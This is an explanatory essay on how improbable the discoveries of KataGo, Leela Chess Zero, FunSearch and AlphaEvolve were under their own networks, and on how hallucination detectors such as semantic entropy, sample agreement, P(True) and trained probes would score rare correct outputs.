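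### What ordinary training left out

Silver argues that enough self-play removes delusions without any special training. In *Playing With, and Against, Computers* (Communications of the ACM), he says that DeepMind collected 100 positions AlphaGo had misjudged, and that AlphaZero judged all of them correctly by the end of its training. Repeated training runs that started from new random weights fixed the same errors in roughly the same order.

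KataGo's results on problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyo-ron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, suggest a limit to this. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. It involves unusual shapes and fights between large groups, where a single move can reverse the result, and some early choices matter a hundred moves later. According to Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu developed KataGo, earlier programs missed many of the key moves, and so did KataGo after its main training run. A program learns most about the positions it plays, and ordinary games hardly ever lead to shapes like these.

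Wu then trained KataGo on the problem for a week, using 28 GPUs and starting from its strongest network. About 70% of the new games began from positions in the problem, and the rest were ordinary games to preserve its general strength. Of the problem games, a sixth started from the original position, and the others started from random positions in earlier human solutions and KataGo's own preferred lines. Wu gave the program no information about which moves people thought best. Since the aim of the problem is to find the best possible score, he also adjusted the points given to White so that the program evaluated each starting position as even, which meant a player had to get the last few points right to win.

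KataGo took most of the week to rediscover the *guzumi*, one of the strangest moves that human analysts had found. It also proposed three new moves in the main line, which changed the expected result from Black winning by three points to White winning by one or two. Early human analysis supported these moves. In some variations KataGo still badly misjudged the outcome, and in others it needed tens of thousands of playouts to settle on what seemed to be the right move.

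This single position took more than a third as much computing time as KataGo's whole main run, which had lasted 19 days on similar hardware. People also helped the program by supplying many of the starting positions. Some games from these positions may have begun after the guzumi, which would have let the network learn how good the resulting positions were before it learned to choose the move. Jane Street leaves open whether KataGo would have explored enough if every game had started from the original position.

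### Correct moves that vanish in the last layers

The networks in these programs may also compute more than their priors show. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) looks for such cases in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela's network is trained much like KataGo's, to predict how search will divide its visits among the moves. It processes a position in 15 successive layers, and a final stage turns the result into move probabilities. The paper uses a technique called the *logit lens*, which feeds the results of earlier layers directly into that final stage, to find the move Leela would choose if processing stopped at each layer.

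They applied it to chess puzzles with one clearly best line and found many "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer ranked the correct solution first but the final output ranked another move higher. They then used criteria from earlier research to select puzzles likely to require looking ahead. The network solved 23,601 of these, and 8,648 were forgotten. For the forgotten puzzles, they also required the full network to give more than 50% to each later correct move once the correct first move had been played, so the network could continue the line even though it did not choose the first move.

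With 15 layers to choose from, some correct answers would turn up by luck, but Sandmann and colleagues also found signs of real calculation. Earlier research had shown that Leela represents future moves inside the network. In the forgotten puzzles, a simple decoder could still read off the third move of the solution, the player's next move after the opponent's reply, with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one mate in two, the final output gave the correct move a probability of 5.8%. This fell to 1.0% when the researchers cut a single connection that carries information back from the third move to the first, so part of the original probability came from looking ahead.

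In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. The network lost the solution late, since it still solved 63.4% of the puzzles just before its last processing step. The researchers suspected a learned preference for safe play, which would suit most positions but not these. They tested this by altering the network's internal activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate, general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved. The experiment supports the researchers' explanation, but they ran it on only one network and did not work out exactly how the preference operates.

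Leela's low priors on the forgotten puzzles are errors even by the standard of its training, which teaches the network to predict the search's visits rather than to solve puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of visits on average, so a prior like 5.8% is far too low. The value output, which estimates the chance of winning, was much more reliable. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the network's preferred move, so one step of search would have exposed the disagreement in nearly every case.

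The network may therefore have found a move in an earlier layer even if its final probability is low. But the last layer's adjustments are usually improvements. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the one that stopped a layer early had a rating of 1,670, against 2,268 for the full network, which should score about 97% against it. With enough search, Leela also solves the forgotten puzzles, but it needs more simulations than it would with priors from the second-to-last layer. On puzzles that the network already solves, the last layer's priors make the search more efficient.

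## How improbable were the discoveries of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve under their own language models?

Sandmann and colleagues could read Leela's prior for a chess move directly from the network. Neither the FunSearch team nor the AlphaEvolve team at DeepMind reports the probability that its language model gave to a winning program, and nobody else appears to have published such a figure. The evidence is therefore indirect, mainly how many programs the models had to write and how often repeated runs succeeded.

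### The cap set problem and the loop

The cap set problem asks for the largest set of points with no three in a line, in a space where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Arithmetic wraps around, so 1 + 2 = 0, and three different points lie in a line when they add up to zero in every coordinate. In two dimensions there are nine points. The points 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set, and no other point can be added because each of the remaining five completes a line with two already in the set. For example, 02 lines up with 00 and 01. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points and far too many possible sets to check one by one. Mathematicians know the exact size of the largest cap set only up to dimension six.

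FunSearch does not ask its language model to list points. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, gave it a short fixed program that ranks all the points with a *priority function*. The program goes down the ranking and adds each point unless it would complete a line. Only the priority function evolves, starting from one that gives every point a priority of 0. Each round has four steps:

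1. **Prompt.** FunSearch picks two stored priority functions, favouring high scores and short code. It writes them out as version 0 and version 1, with the better one second. Below them it adds the heading of a version 2, described as an improved version of version 1, and leaves the body empty.
2. **Proposal.** The language model writes the body. The team used Codey, a Google model for writing code, without training it further on the problem.
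3. **Evaluation.** A computer runs the new function inside the fixed program, checks the resulting set and counts its points.
4. **Storage.** FunSearch throws away functions that crash, take too long or give an invalid set. It stores the others with their scores, ready for later prompts.

FunSearch keeps its stored programs in separate groups, called islands, because otherwise they would come to resemble each other. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from one of the remaining islands.

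In 2023 FunSearch produced a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. A computer can check the set exactly, so the result is verified.

### How often FunSearch succeeded

The team also searched for *admissible sets*, which specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones in higher dimensions. An admissible set consists of strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, with exactly w non-zero digits per string. No two strings have their non-zero digits in the same positions. Any three strings must also have a position where their digits are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2, in some order. A complete set, written I(n,w), has a string for every possible choice of w non-zero positions. I(12,7) therefore has 792 strings and I(15,10) has 3,003.

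Romera-Paredes and colleagues repeated their experiments and counted the successes:

| Result | Runs that found it |
|---|---|
| Cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions | 4 of 140 |
| Complete I(15,10), searching only symmetric sets | 2 of 5 |
| Complete I(12,7) | 3 of 5 |
| Any admissible set that improves the known lower bound on how fast cap sets grow | 15 of 15 |
| A rule for packing items into bins that beats the two standard rules | 10 of 10 |

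FunSearch found the 512-point cap set in one run out of 35 and the better growth bound in every run, though both results were new to mathematicians. A result's novelty to people is therefore a poor predictor of how hard it is for such a system to find.

These are success rates for the whole system, and converting them into probabilities for the language model takes some guesswork. The paper reports that its results took around a million samples. If each of the 140 cap set runs used that many, the system made four discoveries from about 140 million programs, or one discovery per 35 million programs. But this average covers very different prompts. Early prompts contain trivial functions, while the prompt just before a success may contain two functions that nearly reach the record. Consistent with this success rate, the winning function could have had a probability of one in a thousand or one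 in a billion under that last prompt.

One experiment gives a clearer limit for the original prompt. In a search for I(15,10), the team switched off evolution, so the model answered the same starting prompt every time. None of the five runs found a complete set. The published curves run to about 2.5 million programs, so the five runs made roughly 12.5 million attempts in total. If each attempt had a 1 in 4 million chance of success, there would be a 95% chance of at least one success. So the model's probability of writing any function that solves the problem, given only the original prompt, is probably below 1 in 4 million and could be far lower.

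With evolution switched on, reaching the complete set took about two million programs. Ernest Davis (2024), a computer scientist at New York University, obtained exact figures for the best run from DeepMind for his review, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*:

| Calls to the language model | Strings missing from the complete set |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,161 |
| 840 | 468 |
| 88,548 | 75 |
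| 1,732,100 | 0 |

About 94% of the improvement came in the first 5% of the calls. Better programs were common at first and became very rare near the end, even though the prompts kept getting better.

The language model still did far better than random editing. The team replaced it with a hand-made procedure that inserted, deleted and changed operations at random. After more than 50 million programs, every run was still at least 240 strings short of the complete set. By Davis's reading of the curves, random editing needed over a million programs to get within 800 strings, while the best run with the language model got within 468 after 840 calls. Even if a good edit was improbable under the language model, it was much less probable under random editing.

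### Rare among solutions, short to write

All three successful runs on I(12,7) found a set with the same kind of symmetry. The twelve positions form four groups of three, and rotating the digits within any group leaves the set unchanged. According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, fewer than 1% of complete I(12,7) sets are symmetric. If the runs had picked complete sets at random, the chance that all three would be symmetric would have been below one in a million.

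Symmetric sets are rare because each one has many asymmetric versions that are just as good. Swapping all the 1s and 2s at any one position leaves a set admissible, because the rule about three strings treats 1 and 2 alike. Each of the twelve positions can be swapped or left alone, which gives 2^12, or 4,096, versions of a symmetric set. Only 2^4, or 16, of these keep the symmetry, because all three positions in a group must be treated the same way. The other 4,080 are asymmetric, so symmetric sets make up 0.4% of the total.

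A program that generates a symmetric set can apply one rule to every position in a group. A program for an asymmetric version needs the same rule plus a list of exceptions, so it is longer and the language model has more chances to write something else. A symmetric set can therefore be rare among all solutions and still be one of the likelier results of a search through short programs.

It is unclear how much of this preference for short programs comes from the language model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute it partly to the model's training on code written by people. But FunSearch also favours short programs when it builds prompts, and the three runs don't separate the two effects. Davis considers it plausible that the model prefers short code but found no real evidence for it.

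### Did the model know what it was working on?

Davis's main criticism is that FunSearch hardly uses what a language model knows. He writes that the model is not told which problem it is working on or how its output will be used. It sees two functions, writes a third in the same style, and does this millions of times. Even a superhuman mathematician in its place would be unable to use its abilities. He concludes that the technique is among "the most niche and least promising" ways of applying AI to mathematics.

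Part of this is wrong. The example prompt printed by Romera-Paredes and colleagues opens with "Finds large cap sets", and the description of the first function mentions adding an element to the cap set. However, FunSearch removes the code that builds and scores the set, and the prompt gives the order of the two earlier functions but not their scores. The team believes that the model makes little use of the context and mainly supplies varied, valid programs with an occasional interesting idea. So Davis is largely right that the results reveal little mathematical understanding, but the failure of random editing shows that the model still contributed a great deal.

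Davis's doubts about the technique's range have held up less well. In a second review, *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), he accepts that AlphaEvolve has handled enough kinds of problems to show that the approach works beyond a few cases. AlphaEvolve also gives its models more information, because users describe the problem in ordinary language and that description becomes part of the prompt (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026).

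As Davis describes it, FunSearch's prompt includes neither the scores nor the procedure that uses the function the model writes, so the model has little basis for predicting how large the cap set will be. The probability it assigns to a function mostly reflects what code tends to follow two functions like those in the prompt. A low probability is therefore weak evidence that the function will score badly.

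### Six small steps instead of one leap

A program can be wildly improbable under the first prompt and fairly probable under the last. Suppose a winning program is six edits away from the starting program, and at each stage the model proposes the right next edit once in 100 samples. (These probabilities are invented.) Without selection, the model has to get all six right in a row:

(1/100)^6 = 1/1,000,000,000,000

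The chance of the model making all six edits in a single sample is one in a trillion. With selection, the search stores the program after the first correct edit and builds the next prompt from it, so the model then only has to find the second edit. Each edit takes 100 samples on average, so all six take about 600. The search has about a 95% chance of finishing within 1,050 samples.

Six is a realistic length for the chain of programs from the start of a run to its best result. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems that work like AlphaEvolve, and the median length on the mathematical tasks was six.

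In the example, the whole chain has a surprisal of 27.6 nats, three times that of a one-in-10,000 move. Each edit has a surprisal of only 4.6 nats under its own prompt, half that of such a move. Both figures are correct because they refer to different prompts.

This reduction in samples depends on each edit raising the score. Suppose two of the six edits help only in combination. If the search discards the program after the first, the model has to produce both in one sample, which happens once in 10,000 tries. The expected total then rises from 600 samples to 10,400. FunSearch stores every valid program, even those that don't improve the score, so a program with only one of the two edits can survive, and the number of samples needed would usually lie between these figures. The model may also be able to reach an equally good program in several ways, which would make success in a single attempt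 more likely than one in a trillion.

### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve runs a similar loop on larger programs. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes prompts that contain the current program, several earlier ones with their scores, and any instructions, equations or papers the user adds. Two Gemini models, a fast one and a stronger one, propose changes by quoting a passage of code and writing its replacement. The system can evolve whole files of several hundred lines with only thousands of samples, whereas FunSearch used millions to evolve single functions of up to 20 lines.

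Davis calls that drop in the number of samples remarkable and wants to know how the team achieved it. Stronger models and fuller prompts probably made good edits more likely. In the team's tests, removing the problem-specific context made the results worse, as did giving the models the same starting program every time. But using fewer samples doesn't prove that the winning programs were more probable, because AlphaEvolve also does more work per sample. Evaluating one program can take around 100 hours of computing, and many of the evolved programs are themselves search procedures.

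In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used this arrangement, which they call search mode, for many of their 67 problems. Each evolved program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. It may try millions of candidates, and its score is that of the best one it finds. The language model writes the search procedure and never proposes the final construction, so it has no prior for that construction in the sense that AlphaGo had a prior for P10.

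The same is true of AlphaEvolve's best-known result. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers by the textbook method and 49 by Volker Strassen's 1969 method. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Every such method corresponds to a way of splitting a certain three-dimensional table of numbers into simple pieces, with one multiplication per piece. Novikov and colleagues started AlphaEvolve with a standard program that looks for such splits by gradually adjusting random values. After 15 rounds of changes, the program could find a split with 48 pieces. The evaluator rounds the values to whole or half numbers, so the split is exact and the result is verified.

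Hassabis writes that with this discovery AlphaEvolve "had its own Move 37 moment". The comparison works for human expectations, since researchers had failed for 56 years to improve on 49 multiplications in this setting. Davis doubts that the method is of much use, though that doesn't make it less surprising to experts. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so he calculates that for matrices of ordinary numbers the true count lies between 50 and 144.

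There is no evidence that the result was also improbable for the model. The published probability for move 37 is for one move in one position, whereas the language models behind the 48 multiplications only had to propose changes to a numerical program. Several of those changes look routine. One replaced the standard optimiser Adam with a variant called AdamW. In an unrelated image-classification example in the paper, the model makes the same replacement, and its output describes AdamW as "generally a better choice". Another change pulled the values towards whole and half numbers, and the team had asked for nearly whole-number solutions in the prompt. A less ordinary change, labelled "hallucination" in the code, overwrote some values at random during the search.

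Fifteen ordinary changes can add up to a very improbable program. If each has a probability of 1 in 100, the probability of making all of them in one attempt is 1 in 10^30, while a search that keeps each improvement needs about 1,500 samples. That would fit the thousands of samples AlphaEvolve typically uses, but the actual probabilities of the 15 changes are unknown. Hassabis's comparison is fair if it means that the result surprised people, but it is unclear whether Gemini assigned a low probability to any of the steps.

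### How a weaker model can help

An edit's probability also depends on which language model proposes it. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. They tested both on an autocorrelation inequality, which concerns how strongly a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but running it many times was still the least expensive way to beat the published bound, at a total cost of a few dollars. On a harder problem, about Nikodym sets, the cheap model did not reach the most elaborate constructions.

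They also noticed that a run with only expensive models sometimes did worse than one that occasionally used a cheap model too. They suggest that the cheap model's ideas are worse on average but different, so they add variety. Suppose the strong model proposes a necessary edit once in 100,000 samples, and the weak one, having different habits, proposes it once in 1,000. If a tenth of the samples come from the weak model, the overall chance per sample is

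0.9 · 1/100,000 + 0.1 · 1/1,000 ≈ 1/9,200

The search then finds the edit about eleven times faster than with the strong model alone. This only works if the weak model has a reasonable chance of proposing what the strong one overlooks. Novikov and colleagues got worse results on the matrix problem with a single small model than with their usual mixture. Georgiev and colleagues didn't test their explanation directly, but it fits both findings, because a weak model can help when it contributes occasionally and still do worse on its own.

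### Rerunning the prompts behind the breakthroughs

Pelleriti and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how probable a breakthrough is given the prompt that produced it. They saved the exact prompts from their 121 runs, selected 36 programs they describe as breakthroughs, and gave the prompt for each program to a language model ten more times.

In the median case, all ten answers were working programs that the evaluator accepted, and none was identical to the original. The median score was 76% of the original score. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the same prompt can broadly reproduce the gain, though with a different program.

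The lack of exact matches is unsurprising, since the same idea can be written as thousands of different programs. It also sets only a loose upper limit on the original program's probability. A program with a probability of 1 in 100 per attempt has about a 10% chance of appearing in ten attempts, and even one with a probability of 1 in 4 will be absent from all ten about 6% of the time.

The 76% is harder to interpret than the conclusion suggests, because it is a share of the whole score, including what earlier programs had already achieved. If the program in the prompt scored 90 and the breakthrough scored 100, a rerun that scored 76 would have reproduced none of the gain. In one of the paper's examples, an autocorrelation task, reruns recovered 96% of the original score, but the paper labels the pattern "parent-revert", which suggests that they mostly fell back to the level of the earlier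 program. Reruns for a circle-packing task, by contrast, reached almost the full score. The names of two of the four examples mark them as "neutral" and "regress", so not all 36 programs seem to have been improvements.

Chance would also produce some drop in the reruns' scores. A breakthrough is recorded because it was the best of many samples, so new samples from the same prompt should score lower on average. The experiment shows that these prompts reliably lead to working programs, and sometimes to ones as good as the breakthrough. To measure how often they lead to an improvement, the researchers would have to report the share of reruns that beat the earlier program.

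Other results from the same data suggest that many improvements involve no unusual idea. The most common type of edit changed numerical settings. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and adjusted only their numbers with a standard optimisation method, using 24 evaluations each. In 13 of the 15 cases where a comparison was possible, the adjusted program matched or beat the run's final best result. The digits of a setting such as 0.99993 may be improbable even though the idea behind them, making a search cool down slightly more slowly, is ordinary.

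Rarer kinds of edit helped more often. About a tenth of the edits replaced a core part of the algorithm with a substantially different approach, and their odds of raising the score were 1.55 times as high. Edits that added or removed an outside software library had an odds ratio of 3.58, but there were only 104 of them, and this is the one category for which the paper reports that its automatic labels failed a comparison with human labels. Around 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same chain of programs. The models apparently kept returning to the code they were most likely to generate, at the expense of trying something new.

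The improbability of such discoveries can now be measured directly. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks and performs well with open-weight models. With such a model, a researcher could calculate the probability of each edit given the prompt that produced it, and the probability of the finished program given the first prompt. These figures would count each way of writing a program separately, so the researcher would also need to run every prompt many times and group the results by what the programs do.

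## What do hallucination detectors measure, and what would each say about such an output?

Suppose a language model is asked the same question 100 times. It gives answer A 97 times, answer B twice and answer C once, and C is correct. We assume that each answer's share of the samples equals its probability. C resembles a discovery made by search because it is correct and the model rarely produces it. Some uncertainty detectors would reject C, while others would give it the same score as A.

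The reason is that, as Kang and colleagues explain, some detectors score a question together with one particular answer (answer-level), and others score only the question (question-level). Only answer-level scores can differ between A and C.

Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

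### Token and sequence probability

The simplest detectors score an answer y to a question x by its surprisal, −log P(y|x), in total or per token. In the example, the surprisal is 4.6 nats for C and 0.03 for A, so a detector with a probability threshold between 1% and 97% flags C and passes A.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) also tests the largest surprisal of any single token in a sentence. This measure picks up a single improbable token that an average would hide. Of the two 200-token answers compared earlier, the one with a single 1-in-10,000 token scores 9.2 nats and the dull one scores 0.1.

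How well token probabilities detect errors depends heavily on the questions. *PARALLAX* (2026) compared the token probabilities of false and well-supported responses. The AUROC was 0.54 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, and 0.51 on RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stick to the documents supplied. The average log-probabilities of the two groups of responses differed by less than 0.01 nats. The poor result on TruthfulQA is unsurprising, since language models are likely to repeat misconceptions that many people write down. Manakul and colleagues had more success on passages that GPT-3 wrote about individual people. Flagging the least probable sentences gave an average precision of 83%, compared with 73% for random flagging.

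### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, wanted a measure that ignores differences in wording. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model decides.
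3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c to get P(c), and calculate the entropy of the groups.

SE(x) = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

If the model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can stand in for P(c). For the example, this gives

−(0.97 ln 0.97 + 0.02 ln 0.02 + 0.01 ln 0.01) ≈ 0.030 + 0.078 + 0.046 ≈ 0.15 nats

A score of 0.15 nats is low, so the question looks safe. An even split between three answers would give 1.10 nats, and 100 different answers would give 4.6. The formula contains x but not y, so the score is 0.15 whether the user receives A or C. With only ten samples, there is a 74% chance that all of them are A, which would make the estimated entropy exactly zero.

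The result depends on weighting each group by its size, as the standard definition of entropy does. Kang and colleagues print a formula that averages −ln P(c) over the groups without weights. For shares of 97%, 2% and 1%, that formula gives 2.85 nats, more than the 1.10 for an even split, so the same question would look very uncertain.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. In *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) drew ten answers per question from three open-weight models on four question sets. They counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. Depending on the model, the average AUROC was between 0.750 and 0.774 for semantic entropy and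 between 0.616 and 0.657 for length-normalised entropy.

### Agreement among samples

Manakul and colleagues start from one response and draw 20 more to the same prompt. They then ask a language model whether each extra sample supports a given sentence of the response. The score is the average over the N samples:

S = (1/N) Σ xₙ

Here xₙ is 0 if sample n supports the sentence, 1 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if the reply is unclear. If C is the response and the other 99 answers are the samples, none of them supports it, so C scores 1, the worst possible score. If A is the response, 96 samples support it and 3 don't, so A scores about 0.03.

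This check uses the same samples as semantic entropy but counts how many agree with one particular answer, which is why it rejects C. Manakul and colleagues write that a statement found in no other sample is "likely a hallucination". That was a reasonable assumption for their data, because human annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences from GPT-3's passages to be at least partly inaccurate.

Agreement can also serve as a question-level score if the detector looks only at the size of the largest group. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, used it to predict whether the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B could solve a mathematics problem. They counted a problem as solvable if at least one of five sampled answers was right. They scored the predictions by macro F1, which weights solvable and unsolvable problems equally and has a maximum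 of 1. Agreement among five answers scored 0.78, semantic entropy 0.75, and the lowest token probability in a single answer 0.76, so drawing five answers instead of one gained very little.

### Asking the model whether the answer is true

Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) introduced a score called P(True). The model receives the question and a proposed answer and has to judge whether the answer is true. The score is the probability it gives to "True":

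P(True) = P("True" | x, y)

P(True) is an answer-level score, but it need not track the probability that the model produces the answer. A model that writes C once in 100 tries might still assign it a high P(True) when given it to evaluate, just as people can recognise names they can't recall. The numbers 97, 2 and 1 therefore don't determine P(True) for C.

The Anthropic paper reports that P(True) works better if the model also sees a list of its other samples. The list could make P(True) less reliable when the correct answer is rare. If the model sees 97 copies of A, it may favor A because most samples agree on it, which would turn the self-check into another agreement check.

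Kang and colleagues tested P(True) on 1,000 trivia questions and 1,000 school mathematics problems. With LLaMA-3 8B, a small open-weight model, the AUROC was 0.727 on trivia and 0.654 on mathematics. With GPT-4o-mini, it was 0.772 and 0.833. They also had both models state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. For GPT-4o-mini, this method scored higher than P(True) on trivia (0.836) but much lower on mathematics (0.652). Both models are far weaker than those of late 2026. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so it may work considerably better with current models.

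### Reading the model's internal states

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a question and an answer. In the simplest case, h(x, y) is the list of numbers from one layer, and the probe calculates

score = σ(w · h(x, y) + b)

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b by training the probe on answers they have already labelled right or wrong.

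*PARALLAX* compared methods that use internal states. Only two independent methods, both trained probes, consistently beat chance on TruthfulQA and on HaluBench, another collection of true and false responses. Across twelve models, their average AUROC on HaluBench was about 0.88. In Kang and colleagues' tests, one of them, SAPLMA, scored 0.850 on trivia and 0.815 on mathematics, but only 0.651 on long biographies.

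Some of these methods score only the question. Wang and colleagues take an internal vector from each of ten sampled answers and measure how many directions the vectors spread in. Their method averaged between 0.755 and 0.777, slightly above semantic entropy in the same experiment. Like semantic entropy, it gives A and C the same score.

A trained probe can tell A and C apart, but it may not be detecting truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge. Probes therefore work best on errors that have little connection with the question and struggle with errors that come from the same recall process as correct answers. A probe might flag a new mathematical result just because it isn't stored knowledge, though nobody seems to have tested this.

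### One correct answer under three detectors

Published accuracies are weak evidence of how a detector would judge answers like C, because the usual tests hardly ever include them. Farquhar and colleagues graded each model on an answer generated at a temperature of 0.1, and Manakul and colleagues generated their main responses at 0. In the example, the model would return A almost every time at either setting, so a detector could do very well in such tests and still misjudge every rare correct answer.

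Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) included rare answers in *Inside-Out*. They put about 1,700 factual questions to three open-weight models and sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model. If the reference answer was not among them, they added it. They then scored every answer by sequence probability, P(True) and a linear probe. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

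One of their examples asks which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. These are some of the scores from Google's Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Sequence probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

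A threshold on sequence probability would flag "Volvo Buses" and pass "BMW". P(True) would pass both, along with "BMW Group", so it would not help the user choose. Only the probe ranks both correct answers above the wrong ones, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would flag all four, because its highest score is only 0.465. A detector can therefore rank a rare correct answer above wrong ones and still flag it.

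The probe was unreliable too. It put a correct answer first in only 32% of cases, even though every question had at least one correct answer on its list once the reference answers had been added. But across the experiment, P(True) ranked answers better than sequence probability did for every model and type of question, and the probe did better still. So these models could often identify a correct answer that they would almost never have produced.

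### Verdicts on move 37 and a FunSearch program

A Go move is like an answer with a single token. If P10 had a probability of 0.0001, its surprisal was 9.2 nats, and a detector based on the policy network's probabilities would almost certainly flag it. The detector would also flag most other legal moves.

Semantic entropy would score the whole position, with every move as its own group. The published probability of P10 doesn't determine that score, because a move that improbable can occur in a position with high or low entropy. In the illustrative position from the discussion of temperature, where the favourite had a probability of 0.5 and the rare move 0.0001, the entropy is 1.8 nats, and the rare move contributes less than 0.001 of that. If one move had a probability of 99% and a hundred others had 0.01% each, the entropy would be 0.10 nats.

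The result of an agreement check depends on which system produces the samples. If someone draws 20 moves from the policy network, there is a 99.8% chance that none of them is P10, so the check flags P10. If they instead run AlphaGo's whole search 20 times and it picks P10 in 19 of the runs, the check passes the move. The first check compares a move chosen by search with moves sampled without search, and it flags P10 because the search changed the program's choice.

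AlphaGo's networks can't take a question as input, so P(True) doesn't apply to them. The closest substitute is the value network's unpublished rating of the position after the move. A probe would have to be trained on moves labelled good or bad. It might find useful information, since Leela Chess Zero's inner layers often contained a correct move that its final output ranked lower.

A FunSearch program is harder to judge because it is long and the task has many acceptable answers. Almost any function of up to 20 lines has a large total surprisal, so a threshold on that total would flag successful and failed programs alike. A length-normalised score could pass the program if each token is unsurprising in context.

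Researchers have adapted semantic entropy to code by grouping programs that behave alike. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) runs each program on a set of test inputs and groups those with identical outputs. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) groups programs by symbolic execution, which analyses what a program does for general inputs instead of particular ones. If the entropy is above a threshold, the system abstains.

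Such methods work comparatively well on ordinary programming tasks. *Functional Entropy* (2026) tested detectors on code that five language models wrote for more than 1,700 problems in three programming languages. Methods that had a language model decide which programs were functionally equivalent had the highest AUROC in 11 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. When a problem specifies what the program must do, two programs that behave differently can't both be right, so disagreement is evidence of error.

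In FunSearch, a hundred programs can all behave differently and all produce valid cap sets. Suppose a detector compares the sampled priority functions by their outputs on all 6,561 points in eight dimensions. If one function returns exactly twice the priorities of another, the detector would count them as different, even though they rank the points identically and build the same cap set. Grouping the programs by the sets they build would correct this, but 100 samples that build 100 different sets would still have an entropy of 4.6 nats, the maximum for 100 samples. The detector would flag the prompt because FunSearch proposes varied programs, as its designers intended.

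An agreement check would flag the winning program. If the prompt that led to it produces a program with the same behaviour once in 1,000 samples on average, there is a 98% chance that none of 20 new samples will match it.

*Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) gives some indirect evidence about asking a model to judge such programs. It used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to look for bijections, which are exact one-to-one matchings between two kinds of mathematical object. Part of each program's score came from a language model's rating of the program's mathematical interpretation. These ratings were inconsistent, and giving them much weight let chance variation interfere with the search. The paper suggests using language models to filter out programs that cheat, rather than to score the rest. But the model was judging whether an interpretation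 was interesting and useful, which is harder to define than whether a program is correct.

| Detector | What it scores | Answer C | Move 37 | FunSearch's winning program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | The answer | Flags it | Flags it | Flags it by total surprisal, may pass it after length normalisation |
| Semantic entropy | The question | Passes it, and A too | Depends on the other moves | Probably flags the prompt |
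| Agreement among samples | The answer | Flags it | Flags it against the policy's samples, probably passes it against repeated searches | Probably flags it |
| P(True) | The answer | Unknown | Does not apply | Unknown |
| Trained probe | The answer | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Every verdict in the table is deduced from how the method works. For move 37, the verdicts also rely on the published probability, and for FunSearch, on the assumption that new samples would rarely behave like the winning program. The entries marked "unknown" depend on what a particular model or probe has learned, so only an experiment could fill them in.

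### The nearest experiment

No published study appears to have run these detectors on the outputs of AlphaGo, FunSearch or AlphaEvolve. *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2026) instead uses evolutionary search to design detectors.

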